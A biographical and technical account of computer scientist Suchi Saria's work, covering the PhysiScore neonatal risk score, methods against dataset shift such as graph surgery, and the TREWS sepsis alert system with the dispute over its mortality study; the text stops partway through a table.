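# Suchi Saria: A Professional Biography, from Stanford to Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health

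## Training at Stanford and Harvard, and a risk score for premature infants

Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who builds software that warns hospital staff early when a patient is getting worse. She earned her bachelor's degree at Mount Holyoke College in 2004 and her doctorate at Stanford University in 2011, held a fellowship at Harvard in 2011–12, and joined the Johns Hopkins faculty in 2012. Her group published a risk score for septic shock in 2015. In 2018 she founded Bayesian Health, where she is chief executive. The company sells a sepsis warning system that grew out of her university research. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company's device on April 30, 2026. At Johns Hopkins she holds the John C. Malone endowed chair, directs a laboratory for AI and health, and has posts in computer science, medicine and health policy, according to the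 National Academy of Medicine's *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*. Her honors include being named one of MIT Technology Review's 35 innovators under 35 in 2017, a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2018 and an honorary doctorate from Mount Holyoke in 2024.

Saria works in machine learning, which fits a program's predictions to past examples instead of relying on hand-written rules, such as sounding an alarm whenever a heart rate passes some limit. The programmer supplies the records and outcomes of many earlier patients, and an algorithm finds which combinations of measurements tended to come before trouble. Her examples come mostly from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital file on a patient, with vital signs, laboratory results, orders and notes. Much of her later work concerns sepsis, organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection.

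People commonly judge warning systems of this kind by three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, which is what a nurse who has just received an alert needs to know. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. Timmerman Report's *The Other Side of Bayes* (2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one in a thousand people and a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. Among 10,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test flags nearly all of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Only about 10 of the 110 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is roughly 9 percent.

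### Mount Holyoke and Stanford

Saria grew up in Siliguri, in northeastern India, where she took weekend programming classes. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Suchi Saria* (2022), she recalled an early project, a program that drew a clock on the screen. In 2000 she came to Mount Holyoke, a women's college in Massachusetts, where she studied on a full scholarship from Microsoft. Her teachers included Claude Fennema, a roboticist who had worked on Shakey, an early robot that could find its own way through a room. She also spent long hours in laboratories at the nearby University of Massachusetts.

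Saria started at Stanford in 2004 and earned a master's degree in 2008 and a doctorate in 2011, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*. She began with a fellowship from the chip company Rambus. Her main adviser was Daphne Koller, a computer scientist known for her work on probabilistic graphical models. Anna Penn, a pediatrics professor, and Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist, also advised her.

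A probabilistic graphical model treats each quantity of interest as a variable with a range of possible values, some more likely than others, and links the variables that directly affect one another. For example, one variable might be whether an infant has an infection, which nobody can observe directly, and others might be heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count, which an infection tends to change. Given readings for some of these, the rules of probability give a new estimate of how likely an infection is. If the blood count is missing, the estimate can still be calculated from the remaining readings, but it is less certain. This suits hospital data, because instruments slip out of place, staff take measurements at irregular times, and the set of tests varies from patient to patient.

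Saria's thesis, *The Digital Patient* (2011), opens with these difficulties. An infant in intensive care has no medical history but can have more than 1,000 different measurements. They range from ultrasound reports to second-by-second monitor readings, arrive irregularly, and are sometimes missing for reasons connected with the patient's condition. She aimed to show that researchers could still make clinical discoveries from such records, and the thesis has three main parts. One is a method for automatically identifying which patients had which complications, by combining the wording of physicians' notes with events during the hospital stay. This provides the labeled examples that an algorithm needs to learn from. Another is a set of methods for finding recurring shapes in the signals from bedside monitors, which hospitals collected in bulk but hardly used. The work on monitor signals led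 to PhysiScore, a score that estimates a premature infant's risk of serious illness.

### Three hours of monitoring

Saria published PhysiScore in *Science Translational Medicine* on September 8, 2010, while still a graduate student, with Koller, Penn, the neonatal specialist Anand Rajani and the physician Jeffrey Gould. The same five described the study in a patent application, *Medical Scoring Systems and Methods* (Saria, Rajani and colleagues, 2013), which they had first filed the day before the paper came out.

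The researchers studied infants born at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in Palo Alto between March 2008 and March 2009, at 34 weeks of pregnancy or earlier and weighing no more than 2,000 grams. Of the 145 who qualified and had monitor data from the first three hours of life, the researchers excluded seven with major malformations, leaving 138. Pediatric nurses reviewed the records, a physician checked their work, and the team then sorted the infants into two groups. The 35 infants in the high-morbidity group had died or had at least one major complication, such as culture-confirmed sepsis, bleeding in the lungs, severe bleeding in the brain, lasting lung disease, a serious eye disease of prematurity, or necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel dies. The other 103 had only the common problems of prematurity.

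Saria and her co-authors used three signals that the monitors already recorded: heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen saturation. They smoothed the heart and breathing signals with a ten-minute moving average to get a slow trend, then subtracted the trend from the original signal to isolate the quick fluctuations. For each of these two signals, they kept the average, the variability of the trend and the variability of the fluctuations. From the oxygen signal, they took the average and a measure of how long it had stayed below 85 percent. Gestational age and birth weight brought the total to ten inputs.

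The next step was to turn ten numbers into one probability. For each input the researchers fitted two curves, one describing how its values were spread among the sicker infants and one for the healthier infants. The input's contribution, f(v), is the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at the value v measured in a given baby. A value twice as common among the sicker infants contributes log 2, and a value equally common in both groups contributes nothing. This allows for relationships that a straight line would miss: a breathing rate between 35 and 75 a minute went with health, while both higher and lower rates went with illness. A logistic function, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, then combines the contributions:

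P(high morbidity) = 1 / (1 + exp(b + w₀c + w₁f(v₁) + … + w₁₀f(v₁₀)))

Here c is the logarithm of the ratio of sicker to healthier infants in the whole group, and the algorithm learns b and the weights w from the data. In this form of the formula, an input that raises the risk gets a negative weight. A penalty on large weights makes the algorithm less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

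Koller's influence is easiest to see in an extended version that included laboratory tests. Doctors tend to order a blood gas measurement only for infants who look very ill, so a missing result is a mildly good sign. The researchers therefore had the model learn how often the test was missing in each group and use that as evidence too. They assumed that routine blood counts were missing by chance, so a missing count added nothing to the score.

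### How well it predicted

There were too few infants to set a large group aside for testing, so the researchers fitted the model to 137 infants, predicted the outcome of the one left out, and repeated this for every infant. They judged the predictions mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sicker infant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthier one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared PhysiScore with three established scores for newborns, which use information such as laboratory values, blood pressure and malformations.

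| Score | Any major complication | Infection | Heart and lung complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP-II | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CRIB | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SNAPPE-II | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PhysiScore | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The first column is more reliable than the other two, for which the researchers compared infants who had the complication in question only with the healthy group. Leaving out infants who were seriously ill in other ways makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

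Gestational age and birth weight, which any nursery already has, reached 0.85 on their own. Adding the monitor signals raised this to about 0.91, a difference unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), and adding laboratory tests as well raised it only to 0.92. This last result may be the study's most practical one for a neonatal unit, since it suggests that a few hours of signals from skin sensors provide most of the predictive information a blood sample would add. Short-term fluctuations mattered most among the signals. Low short-term variability in heart rate was associated with higher risk, as obstetricians already knew from monitoring during labor, and so were changes in the short-term variability of breathing, which clinicians rarely looked at.

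The best-known comparison is with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's color, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing minutes after birth. Stanford Children's Health (2010) put PhysiScore's "accuracy" at between 91 and 98 percent in its press release, against 69 to 74 percent for Apgar. Later accounts often shortened this to 90 percent accuracy. The PhysiScore range matches the AUC values in the bottom row of the table, so it describes how well the score ranks infants, and the Apgar figures are presumably AUCs as well. Apgar is also a weak benchmark, since SNAPPE-II already includes the five-minute Apgar score and PhysiScore's lead over SNAPPE-II was much smaller.

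When the researchers flagged every infant with a probability above 0.5, they reported a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. At those rates, the score caught about 30 of the 35 infants with major complications, missed five, and wrongly flagged about five of the 103 others, for a positive predictive value near 86 percent. But a quarter of the infants in this group had major complications. In a nursery where only one infant in twenty did, slightly more than half of all flags would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

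These figures rest on 138 infants, 35 of them seriously ill, so a few babies could change them noticeably. All 138 were born in one specialist hospital within about a year. Leaving out one infant at a time guards against a model that fits only the infants it was trained on, but it cannot show how well the score would work with other monitors, other staff or a different mix of patients. The researchers also said they used the first three hours partly because that window yielded the highest sensitivity. If they chose it using the same infants, the results probably overstate the score's accuracy slightly. By comparison, a different Stanford team that later predicted newborn complications from the records of mothers and babies had data on 32,354 births, according to Stanford Medicine's *Predicting preemie health*.

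The study also did not test whether using PhysiScore would help infants. The researchers computed the score from stored recordings, and no doctor or nurse acted on it. Saria told WBUR (2010) that hospitals could run it cheaply on existing bedside monitors and decide better which infants to move to a specialty hospital. A trial would be needed to show whether those decisions would improve and whether infants would do better as a result. Such trials are feasible in neonatal units. In a large randomized trial of very small premature infants, another research group showed clinicians a score based on heart rate patterns, and deaths associated with sepsis fell by 40 percent.

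### The Harvard year

After her doctorate, Saria won a Computing Innovation Fellowship, funded by the National Science Foundation. The program began during the financial crisis, when universities were hiring few people and computer scientists feared that a generation of new PhDs would leave research permanently. It gave them one or two years of postdoctoral work. *Announcing the 2011 Computing Innovation Fellows* (Gianchandani, 2011) listed 20 fellows chosen from 177 applicants. Saria went to Children's Hospital Boston, a Harvard teaching hospital, where Kenneth Mandl, who works on medical informatics, mentored her.

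Times Higher Education dates Saria's Harvard fellowship to 2011–12, and Johns Hopkins Medicine says she joined its faculty in 2012. An undated talk announcement from the University of Maryland describes her as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins who was also visiting Harvard Medical School "this year". Most likely, she accepted the Johns Hopkins post before the fellowship ended and held both titles for a few months. By the summer of 2012 she was in Baltimore, with appointments in computer science and in health policy and management. That August, the editor's introduction to *Recapping the 2012 MUCMD Symposium* (Saria, 2012), a report on a meeting about medical data that she had helped to organize, described her as having "recently joined" Johns Hopkins.

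## The Johns Hopkins laboratory and the problem of models that fail in new hospitals

Saria began at Johns Hopkins as an assistant professor in the schools of engineering and public health. She also has a joint appointment in health system informatics at the medical school, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. She has directed her laboratory, now called the Machine Learning, AI and Healthcare Lab, since 2013. In 2017 she became founding director of research and technical strategy at the Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare. By 2018 she was an associate professor with tenure and held the John C. Malone endowed chair.

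Published biographies give Saria different ranks. PMWC, a precision medicine conference, lists her as a professor, while her Johns Hopkins Medicine profile, which has no entries later than 2016, lists her as an assistant professor. In November 2025 the JHU Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare (2025) called her "John C. Malone Associate Professor of Computer Science". The center distinguishes between the two ranks, since it had called her colleague Mark Dredze "John C. Malone Professor" a month earlier, so she was probably an associate professor as of late 2025.

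In TWIML AI's *Suchi Saria*, Saria says her laboratory first chooses diseases where machine learning could help and finds out where existing techniques fall short. The group then designs new statistical methods to fill the gaps. Its early projects varied widely. One aimed to make intensive care safer by using sensors in patients' rooms to detect steps that staff had missed, such as washing their hands. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation supported it with $1.5 million.

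### Scleroderma and Parkinson's disease

Scleroderma is an autoimmune disease that hardens the skin and can scar the lungs and other organs. Some patients' lungs fail within a few years while others' hardly change, so an average forecast is of little use. Saria and Peter Schulam, a computer scientist in her group, built a model that predicts a patient's future lung function from past measurements. It combines the pattern typical of all patients, the pattern of a subgroup whose disease progresses similarly, and the patient's own departures from both. The algorithm infers the subgroups from the records, without anyone labeling them in advance. As new measurements arrive, the forecast relies less on the group and more on the individual. On records of scleroderma patients, the model predicted later lung function more accurately than earlier methods did.

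Saria's work on Parkinson's disease addressed a shortage of measurements. A neurologist may see a patient only a few times a year, but tremor and stiffness can change within hours as a dose of medicine wears off. In a 2018 study in *JAMA Neurology*, Saria and her co-authors had people perform short tasks with a smartphone, such as speaking, tapping the screen and walking. A machine learning model combined the recordings into a single severity score, which agreed closely with standard clinical ratings. AcademyHealth, a health research organization, describes the work as a first demonstration that readily available sensors could track symptoms at home. Doctors might use such a score to adjust treatment, but its agreement with clinical ratings does not show that patients would do better as a result.

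### How a change of hospital misleads a model

A model built in one hospital, as PhysiScore was, can fail in another because the data it was trained on differ from the data it is used on. Researchers call this difference dataset shift. Much of Saria's theoretical work since about 2017 has been about building models that can withstand it.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to use it to decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had died less often because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide admissions, before patients received that care, they could have sent home some of the patients who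 most needed to be admitted.

In an invented example, two hospitals differ only in how their doctors order a blood test. Each has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain illness. Doctors at hospital A order the test for 80 percent of the sick patients and 10 percent of the others, so they test 80 sick and 90 healthy people. A test order there is a strong sign of illness, because 47 percent of tested patients are sick, compared with about 2 percent of untested patients. Hospital B tests 95 percent of its patients, sick or healthy. Of the 950 people tested there, 95 are sick, or 10 percent, the same rate as among the untested. A model that learned at hospital A to treat a test order as a sign of illness would predict about 447 sick people among those 950.

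Hospital B could fix this by collecting its own data and retraining the model, and most methods for handling dataset shift need data from the new site. Saria's group wanted to protect models against shift before any such data existed, when the developers might not know where a model would be used.

### Graph surgery

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2019), Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed a method called graph surgery. It begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Suppose the two hospitals' records also show who has a fever. The illness causes fever and leads doctors to order tests, so one arrow runs from illness to fever and another from illness to test order.

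The modeler then marks every variable whose causes may work differently at another hospital. Here that is the test order, because each hospital has its own testing policy. Next, the modeler deletes all arrows into the marked variables. This treats test orders as if someone had set them without regard to who was ill, so an order no longer counts as evidence of illness. The model predicts from the remaining relationships, in this case the one between illness and fever.

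Suppose that at both hospitals 60 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones have a fever, and that doctors ignore fever when ordering tests. The table gives the chance that a patient with both a fever and a test order is ill.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of illness | 73% | 25% |
| Prediction from fever and test order, trained at A | 73% | 73% |
| Prediction after graph surgery, trained at A | 25% | 25% |

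After surgery, the model is right at hospital B, where the ordinary model is off by a factor of three. But its estimate for these patients at hospital A is much too low, because it doesn't use a clue that was reliable there.

In this example, surgery means leaving out the test order, which a careful modeler might have done anyway. Subbaswamy and his co-authors used a harder case to show how the two approaches differ. A clinic wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records do not contain, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Prescribing habits vary between hospitals, so aspirin use is the marked variable.

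Leaving out aspirin does not solve the problem here. The link between chest pain and cancer depends on how many patients take a painkiller, so a model that used pain alone would still go wrong when prescribing habits changed. The only safe choice by that route is to leave out both, and then the model can do no more than quote the average cancer rate. Surgery removes the arrow from smoking to aspirin but keeps the arrow from aspirin to pain. With T for cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin, the prediction becomes

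P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

The notation do(A) means that aspirin use is treated as if someone had set it from outside. To use the formula, one calculates the right-hand side for cancer and for no cancer, then scales the two results to add up to one. Suppose 10 percent of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 60 percent of those with cancer and 20 percent of the others have chest pain, and with aspirin those figures are 30 and 5 percent. A patient in pain who takes no aspirin then has a 25 percent chance of cancer, while a patient in pain despite aspirin has a 40 percent chance. The model still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, because aspirin affects pain the same way everywhere, but it no longer uses aspirin as evidence that the patient smokes, because that inference works only where doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers.

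Real graphs contain many unrecorded causes like smoking, so the required probabilities may be impossible to calculate from the available data once the arrows are removed. Graph surgery checks this with an existing procedure, the ID algorithm, which either finds a formula in terms of the recorded variables or shows that none exists. The method runs the check for every combination of the unmarked inputs and keeps the usable formula that predicts best on held-out data from the original setting. Any machine learning technique can estimate the pieces of the formula. The exhaustive search limits the method in practice because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. A hospital record can hold hundreds of inputs, and twenty already give about a million combinations.

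The method can also handle changes in the link between an illness and its causes, for example when the link between smoking and cancer differs from place to place. It then also deletes the arrows into the illness and predicts from the illness's effects alone. Methods that only choose which inputs to keep cannot make stable predictions in this case.

Two theorems establish that the method is sound and complete. Soundness means that the predictions of any model it returns do not depend on any mechanism the modeler marked as changeable. Completeness means that if it returns nothing, no stable model of this kind exists. The method also provably succeeds on every problem that can be solved by choosing inputs, and on some that cannot. All of these results assume the graph is correct, and none guarantees that a stable model will be accurate enough to use.

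### Tests on sepsis records and bicycle rentals

The group had already tried a related method on hospital data. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) used the records of 27,633 Johns Hopkins patients, of whom 388 had sepsis with a blood disorder. They simplified the problem by using only one laboratory value, the international normalized ratio (INR), which is higher when blood clots more slowly. The other inputs were age, seven chronic conditions and five kinds of treatment. A domain expert helped them draw the graph. Treatments such as blood thinners also change the INR, so the researchers estimated the effects of treatment, chronic illness and age and subtracted them to approximate what each patient's INR would have been without those effects.

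To create a shift, they set aside a third of the patients as an unaltered test group. They then removed about 90 percent of the remaining patients who had received treatment but did not have sepsis. In the altered data, treatment looked like a sign of sepsis, much as a test order did at hospital A. They compared an ordinary model with the adjusted one using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. This measure suits rare conditions because it penalizes false alarms heavily.

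On altered data like that used for training, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the adjusted model 0.38. On the unaltered patients, the adjusted model did better, scoring 0.30 against 0.24. Both scores fell partly because sepsis was rarer in the unaltered group, at 1.4 percent against 2 percent, which lowers this measure for any model, but that cannot explain why the ranking reversed. The experiment was still a favorable test, because the researchers created the shift themselves and knew exactly where it was. All the patients also came from one institution, so the experiment did not test how the models perform when moved between real hospitals.

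In the graph surgery paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a public dataset of 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and weather over two years. In the simulations, which followed the lung cancer graph, ordinary regression predicted best in settings close to the training data, but its error grew rapidly as the settings became less similar, while the error of graph surgery stayed about the same. For the bicycle data, the researchers trained each model on three seasons of a year and predicted rentals in the fourth, which gave eight tests over the two years.

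Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons. Anchor regression, a competing method that guards only against shifts up to a chosen size, was best or tied for best in the other five. The authors noted that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression in the seasons where regression did badly. It did so in three of four such seasons, but in the one where regression did worst, surgery had an even higher error, 54.8 against 47.7. The authors did not know the true causal graph for bicycle rentals and had to propose one, so a mistake in the graph may partly explain this result.

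### Objections and replies

The main objection to the method is that a hospital will seldom know its causal graph. Someone has to decide which variables affect one another, which hidden causes they share, and which relationships could differ elsewhere. If they miss a policy that varies between hospitals, the method will class a model as stable even though it can fail at the next hospital. The training data may not reveal the mistake if they all came from hospitals with the same policy.

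The authors acknowledged that drawing the graph generally takes expert knowledge, and suggested that where that knowledge is missing, algorithms could infer possible graphs from data. In the paper with Chen, Subbaswamy and colleagues added that data often fit several graphs equally well, and that one could check how much the resulting model changes from one graph to another. This check is sensible, but it cannot reveal a change in practice that no one has recorded or imagined. For the experiment in that paper, again with the bicycle data, they had no graph, so they looked for stable inputs by comparing the seasons directly.

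The other serious objection is the loss of accuracy shown in the table for hospitals A and B. The paper with Chen measured this loss on the bicycle data. In the season used for training, a model using all the inputs had a median error of 37, against 41 for a model limited to the stable inputs. The full model was also better on average in the other seasons, with an error of 51 against 58. The stable model was more consistent, with errors in new seasons covering a range of 35, compared with 105 for the full model. Someone planning a bicycle fleet might reasonably prefer the full model because it is better on average.

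The authors replied that the right choice depends on how large a shift one expects and how much harm a bad failure would do. In a simulation that varied the likely size of the shift, the full model had the lower average error in about two-thirds of the settings, all with smaller shifts, but its worst case was worse in every setting. They argued that worst cases may deserve more weight where safety is at stake, such as in medicine. They also offered a compromise, which starts with the stable model and adds back unstable inputs as long as these lower the expected error. This requires a good estimate of how much hospitals differ, and in the simulation the compromise had the same poor worst cases as the full model until the expected shifts became large.

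The question was still open for Saria's work in 2026. Federal regulators had already cleared her company's sepsis software when TIME's *Suchi Saria* (2026), published that August, said she must now show that its reported gains hold up in hospitals with different patients, practices and record systems. A theorem about a graph cannot settle this, because nobody can be sure the graph includes every difference that matters. Each new hospital will have to compare the software's predictions with what happens to its own patients.

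### Honors

Saria's early awards came from both medicine and computer science. The Society of Critical Care gave her its annual scientific award in 2014, and the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named her one of "AI's 10 to Watch" in 2015. In 2016 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave her an early career spotlight, and *Popular Science* named her to its Brilliant 10. According to *Times Higher Education*, she also received a Young Faculty Award that year from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department.

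In 2017, *MIT Technology Review* named Saria to the humanitarian category of its Innovators Under 35 list for using existing medical data to predict the risk of sepsis. In 2018, she received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation awards to early-career researchers for their overall record and promise. The World Economic Forum made her a Young Global Leader the same year, and in August 2026 *TIME* included her in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

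## The sepsis warning system and the dispute over whether it saved lives

Saria's best-known project is a warning system for sepsis. She said in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* that sepsis killed her nephew. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and some 270,000 of them die. Treatment works best early, but early signs such as fever and confusion have many other causes in hospital patients. Older systems sound an alarm when a patient has any two of four such signs, which happens so often that many staff ignore the alarms.

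### TREWScore

The group began with septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low even after the patient has received fluids. *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria, 2015) used the records of 16,234 intensive care patients who had stayed at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2007. About 14 percent of them had gone into shock. Katharine Henry, the lead author, and her colleagues fitted their model to 13,181 of the patients, chosen at random, and kept the other 3,053 for testing.

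They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how soon an event is likely to happen:

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) exp(Xβ)

Here λ(t | X) is the risk that shock sets in at time t for a patient with measurements X. The baseline risk λ₀(t) is the same for everyone, and the weights β raise or lower it according to each patient's measurements. With a weight of 0.7, each one-unit rise in a measurement roughly doubles the risk, because exp(0.7) is about 2. The researchers started with 54 candidate inputs and applied a penalty, called the lasso, that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The final model used 27, including blood pressure, breathing rate and the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure.

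Treatment made the records hard to learn from. If a patient with severe sepsis receives a large dose of fluids and never goes into shock, nobody knows whether the fluids prevented it. Counting such patients as safe would repeat the mistake of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. For these patients, Hager and colleagues therefore considered the outcome unknown from the moment of treatment. Other patients went into shock despite treatment, but the treatment might have delayed the onset. For them, the researchers drew plausible onset times at random to make 100 versions of the data. They then fitted a model to each version and averaged the predictions.

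On the test patients, TREWScore had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.73 for a standard warning score. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 85 percent and its specificity 67 percent, while a routine screening rule had a sensitivity of 74 percent at a similar specificity. TREWScore flagged the patients it caught a median of 28.2 hours before septic shock, and it flagged more than two-thirds of them before any sign of organ damage from sepsis.

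These rates imply that the score flagged about 387 of the 455 test patients who went into shock and about 840 of the 2,556 who did not, so roughly 31 percent of flagged patients went into shock. The counting method was also generous, since a patient counted as caught if the score crossed the threshold at any time before shock, even days earlier. Some of the longest warnings may have been luck, because the score also crossed the threshold for a third of the patients who never went into shock.

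The researchers asked for tests in other hospitals, and a Dutch team tried to prepare one. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, searched for the 54 candidate inputs in the records of a hospital in Utrecht. They found that 31 were ready to use, seven needed new units, 14 had to be built from other data, one required a text search, and one was too vaguely defined to reproduce. In a larger set of records from the same Boston hospital, they found that half of the shock cases began within 19.6 hours of admission to intensive care, which is hard to reconcile with a median warning of 28.2 hours. The two teams probably dated the onset of shock differently. The Dutch team stopped before measuring the score's accuracy because the work seemed too great for the likely benefit.

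### How TREWS worked on the ward

TREWS, the later system, was designed to detect sepsis itself and covered emergency departments and general wards as well as intensive care. The developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals. It used vital signs, laboratory results, notes, procedures, past illnesses and medicines. It excluded antibiotics, presumably because an order for them shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. Before each hospital switched it on, the team set the alert threshold so that TREWS would have caught 80 percent of that hospital's past sepsis cases.

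Clinicians wanted alerts they could check at the bedside, so the version at the first hospital issued an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This removed much of the early warning that TREWScore had seemed to offer.

An alert appeared as an icon in the list of patients and did not pop up or block other work. A doctor who clicked the icon saw the measurements behind the alert, with the most influential ones starred. The doctor could then confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived, and could order treatment from the same page. Nurses could review an alert first and pass it on to a doctor.

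*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses at the first hospital, a 285-bed community hospital. All 20 preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced, which one doctor called "irritating". None fully understood how the model worked, but they used it anyway. Several worried that colleagues would come to rely on such tools and stop assessing patients for themselves.

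### What the 2022 studies measured

In July 2022 Saria's group published two studies of TREWS in *Nature Medicine*, one on how clinicians used it and one on what happened to patients. The studies covered two academic and three community hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system.

The study of TREWS's use covered 469,419 patient encounters between April 2018 and March 2020, of which the system flagged 31,591. The researchers later applied fixed criteria to the records and counted 9,805 cases of sepsis. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these cases, a sensitivity of 82 percent. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those.

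The 38 percent figure measures how often clinicians agreed with the alert. The alert's positive predictive value was about 25 percent, since only 8,033 of the 31,591 flags were correct by the researchers' criteria. The two figures differ mainly because about half of the patients in whom clinicians confirmed sepsis did not meet those criteria. The same counts imply a specificity of about 95 percent, but sepsis was present in only 2 percent of encounters, so false alerts outnumbered true ones by about three to one.

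Among sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others, after statistical adjustment. Part of this difference follows almost automatically from how the groups were defined, because a doctor who has just recorded a diagnosis of sepsis will usually order antibiotics, and the comparison group included patients whose doctors had dismissed the alert. The difference was 1.12 hours when the researchers compared patients whose alert a doctor had evaluated within three hours, whether or not the doctor confirmed it, with patients whose alert no doctor had evaluated in that time.

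For the mortality study, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The researchers analyzed the 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients but not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and other characteristics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, a relative difference of 18.7 percent. These figures imply a mortality of roughly 17.6 percent without prompt confirmation and 14.3 percent with it.

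If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved about 140 of the 4,220 patients. Publicity for the study made a larger claim. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* directed readers to an article headlined "AI Speeds Sepsis Detection to Prevent Hundreds of Deaths".

Accounts of the research also differ on the number of patients. Bayesian Health announced 764,707 encounters, and *Scientific American* reported more than 760,000. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is helping doctors identify and treat sepsis hours earlier* (2022) gave 590,000 patients treated with the system and 173,931 earlier cases. The company probably counted both groups, since the exact number of treated patients, 590,736, plus the earlier cases comes to 764,667, only 40 short of the company's total. The total of 469,419 comes from the study of the system's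 use, which presumably covered a shorter period or had narrower entry rules.

### The critique

The mortality study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or slow confirmation, which left it open to confounding, a distortion that arises when the groups compared differ in something besides the treatment that also affects the outcome. In an invented example, TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and staff already suspect it in half of them. The death rate is 12 percent in that half and 20 percent in the other half, where it is higher because the illness is harder to recognize. Clinicians promptly confirm 70 percent of the alerts on patients they already suspected and 30 percent of the rest. Mortality is then 14.4 percent with prompt confirmation and 17.6 percent without it, even if the alerts changed nobody's treatment.

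*Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of objection within weeks. Nemati and Shashikumar had co-founded Healcisio, a competing company. The paper pointed out that every patient in the comparison had received an alert, so the study never compared care with TREWS to care without it. Staff might have responded promptly because they were already working on the case, or slowly because the department was crowded, laboratory results were late, the patient was frail or complicated, or false alarms had distracted them. TREWS issued alerts only after symptoms that doctors could verify had appeared, so the alerts tended to arrive while doctors were already gathering evidence.

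To show how large such a bias could be, they took records of 663,221 emergency visits from two health systems and invented an alert with no medical content. For each patient, a computer simulated repeated flips of a fair coin from arrival, and the first head set off the alert. They then sorted patients by lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen and which doctors often measure when they suspect sepsis. Patients who already had a result above 1 millimole per liter had a 60 percent chance of joining the "prompt" group, and everyone else joined the "slow" group. As in the TREWS study, they analyzed only sepsis patients who got their first antibiotic after the alert.

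The imaginary alert appeared to save lives. In one health system, 3.3 percent of the prompt group died, against 6.4 percent of the slow group. In the other, the figures were 3.6 and 5.1 percent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and lactate level, and disappeared only when they also adjusted for whether a lactate result had been available. The TREWS study had adjusted for abnormal lactate values but not for whether anyone had ordered the test.

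Nemati and colleagues also noted that sepsis patients TREWS did not flag had lower unadjusted mortality than those whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed. This point is weaker than the coin-flip experiment, because patients an alert misses are often less visibly ill.

### The reply

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied in September in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They argued that the experiment assumed its own conclusion, because it could show severe bias in the TREWS study only if real clinicians confirmed alerts the way the coin-flip rule did, and the critics had offered no evidence that they do. They also argued that clinicians would soon stop using an alert that went off at random, so the timing and accuracy of a real alert must affect how they respond. In their view, the critics had merely rediscovered that patients do better when doctors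 recognize sepsis early.

They then repeated their analysis with the missing information, adding the time of day, how busy the unit was with new admissions, and how many alerts it had received. They also added whether and when staff had ordered lactate, blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert.

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
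|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
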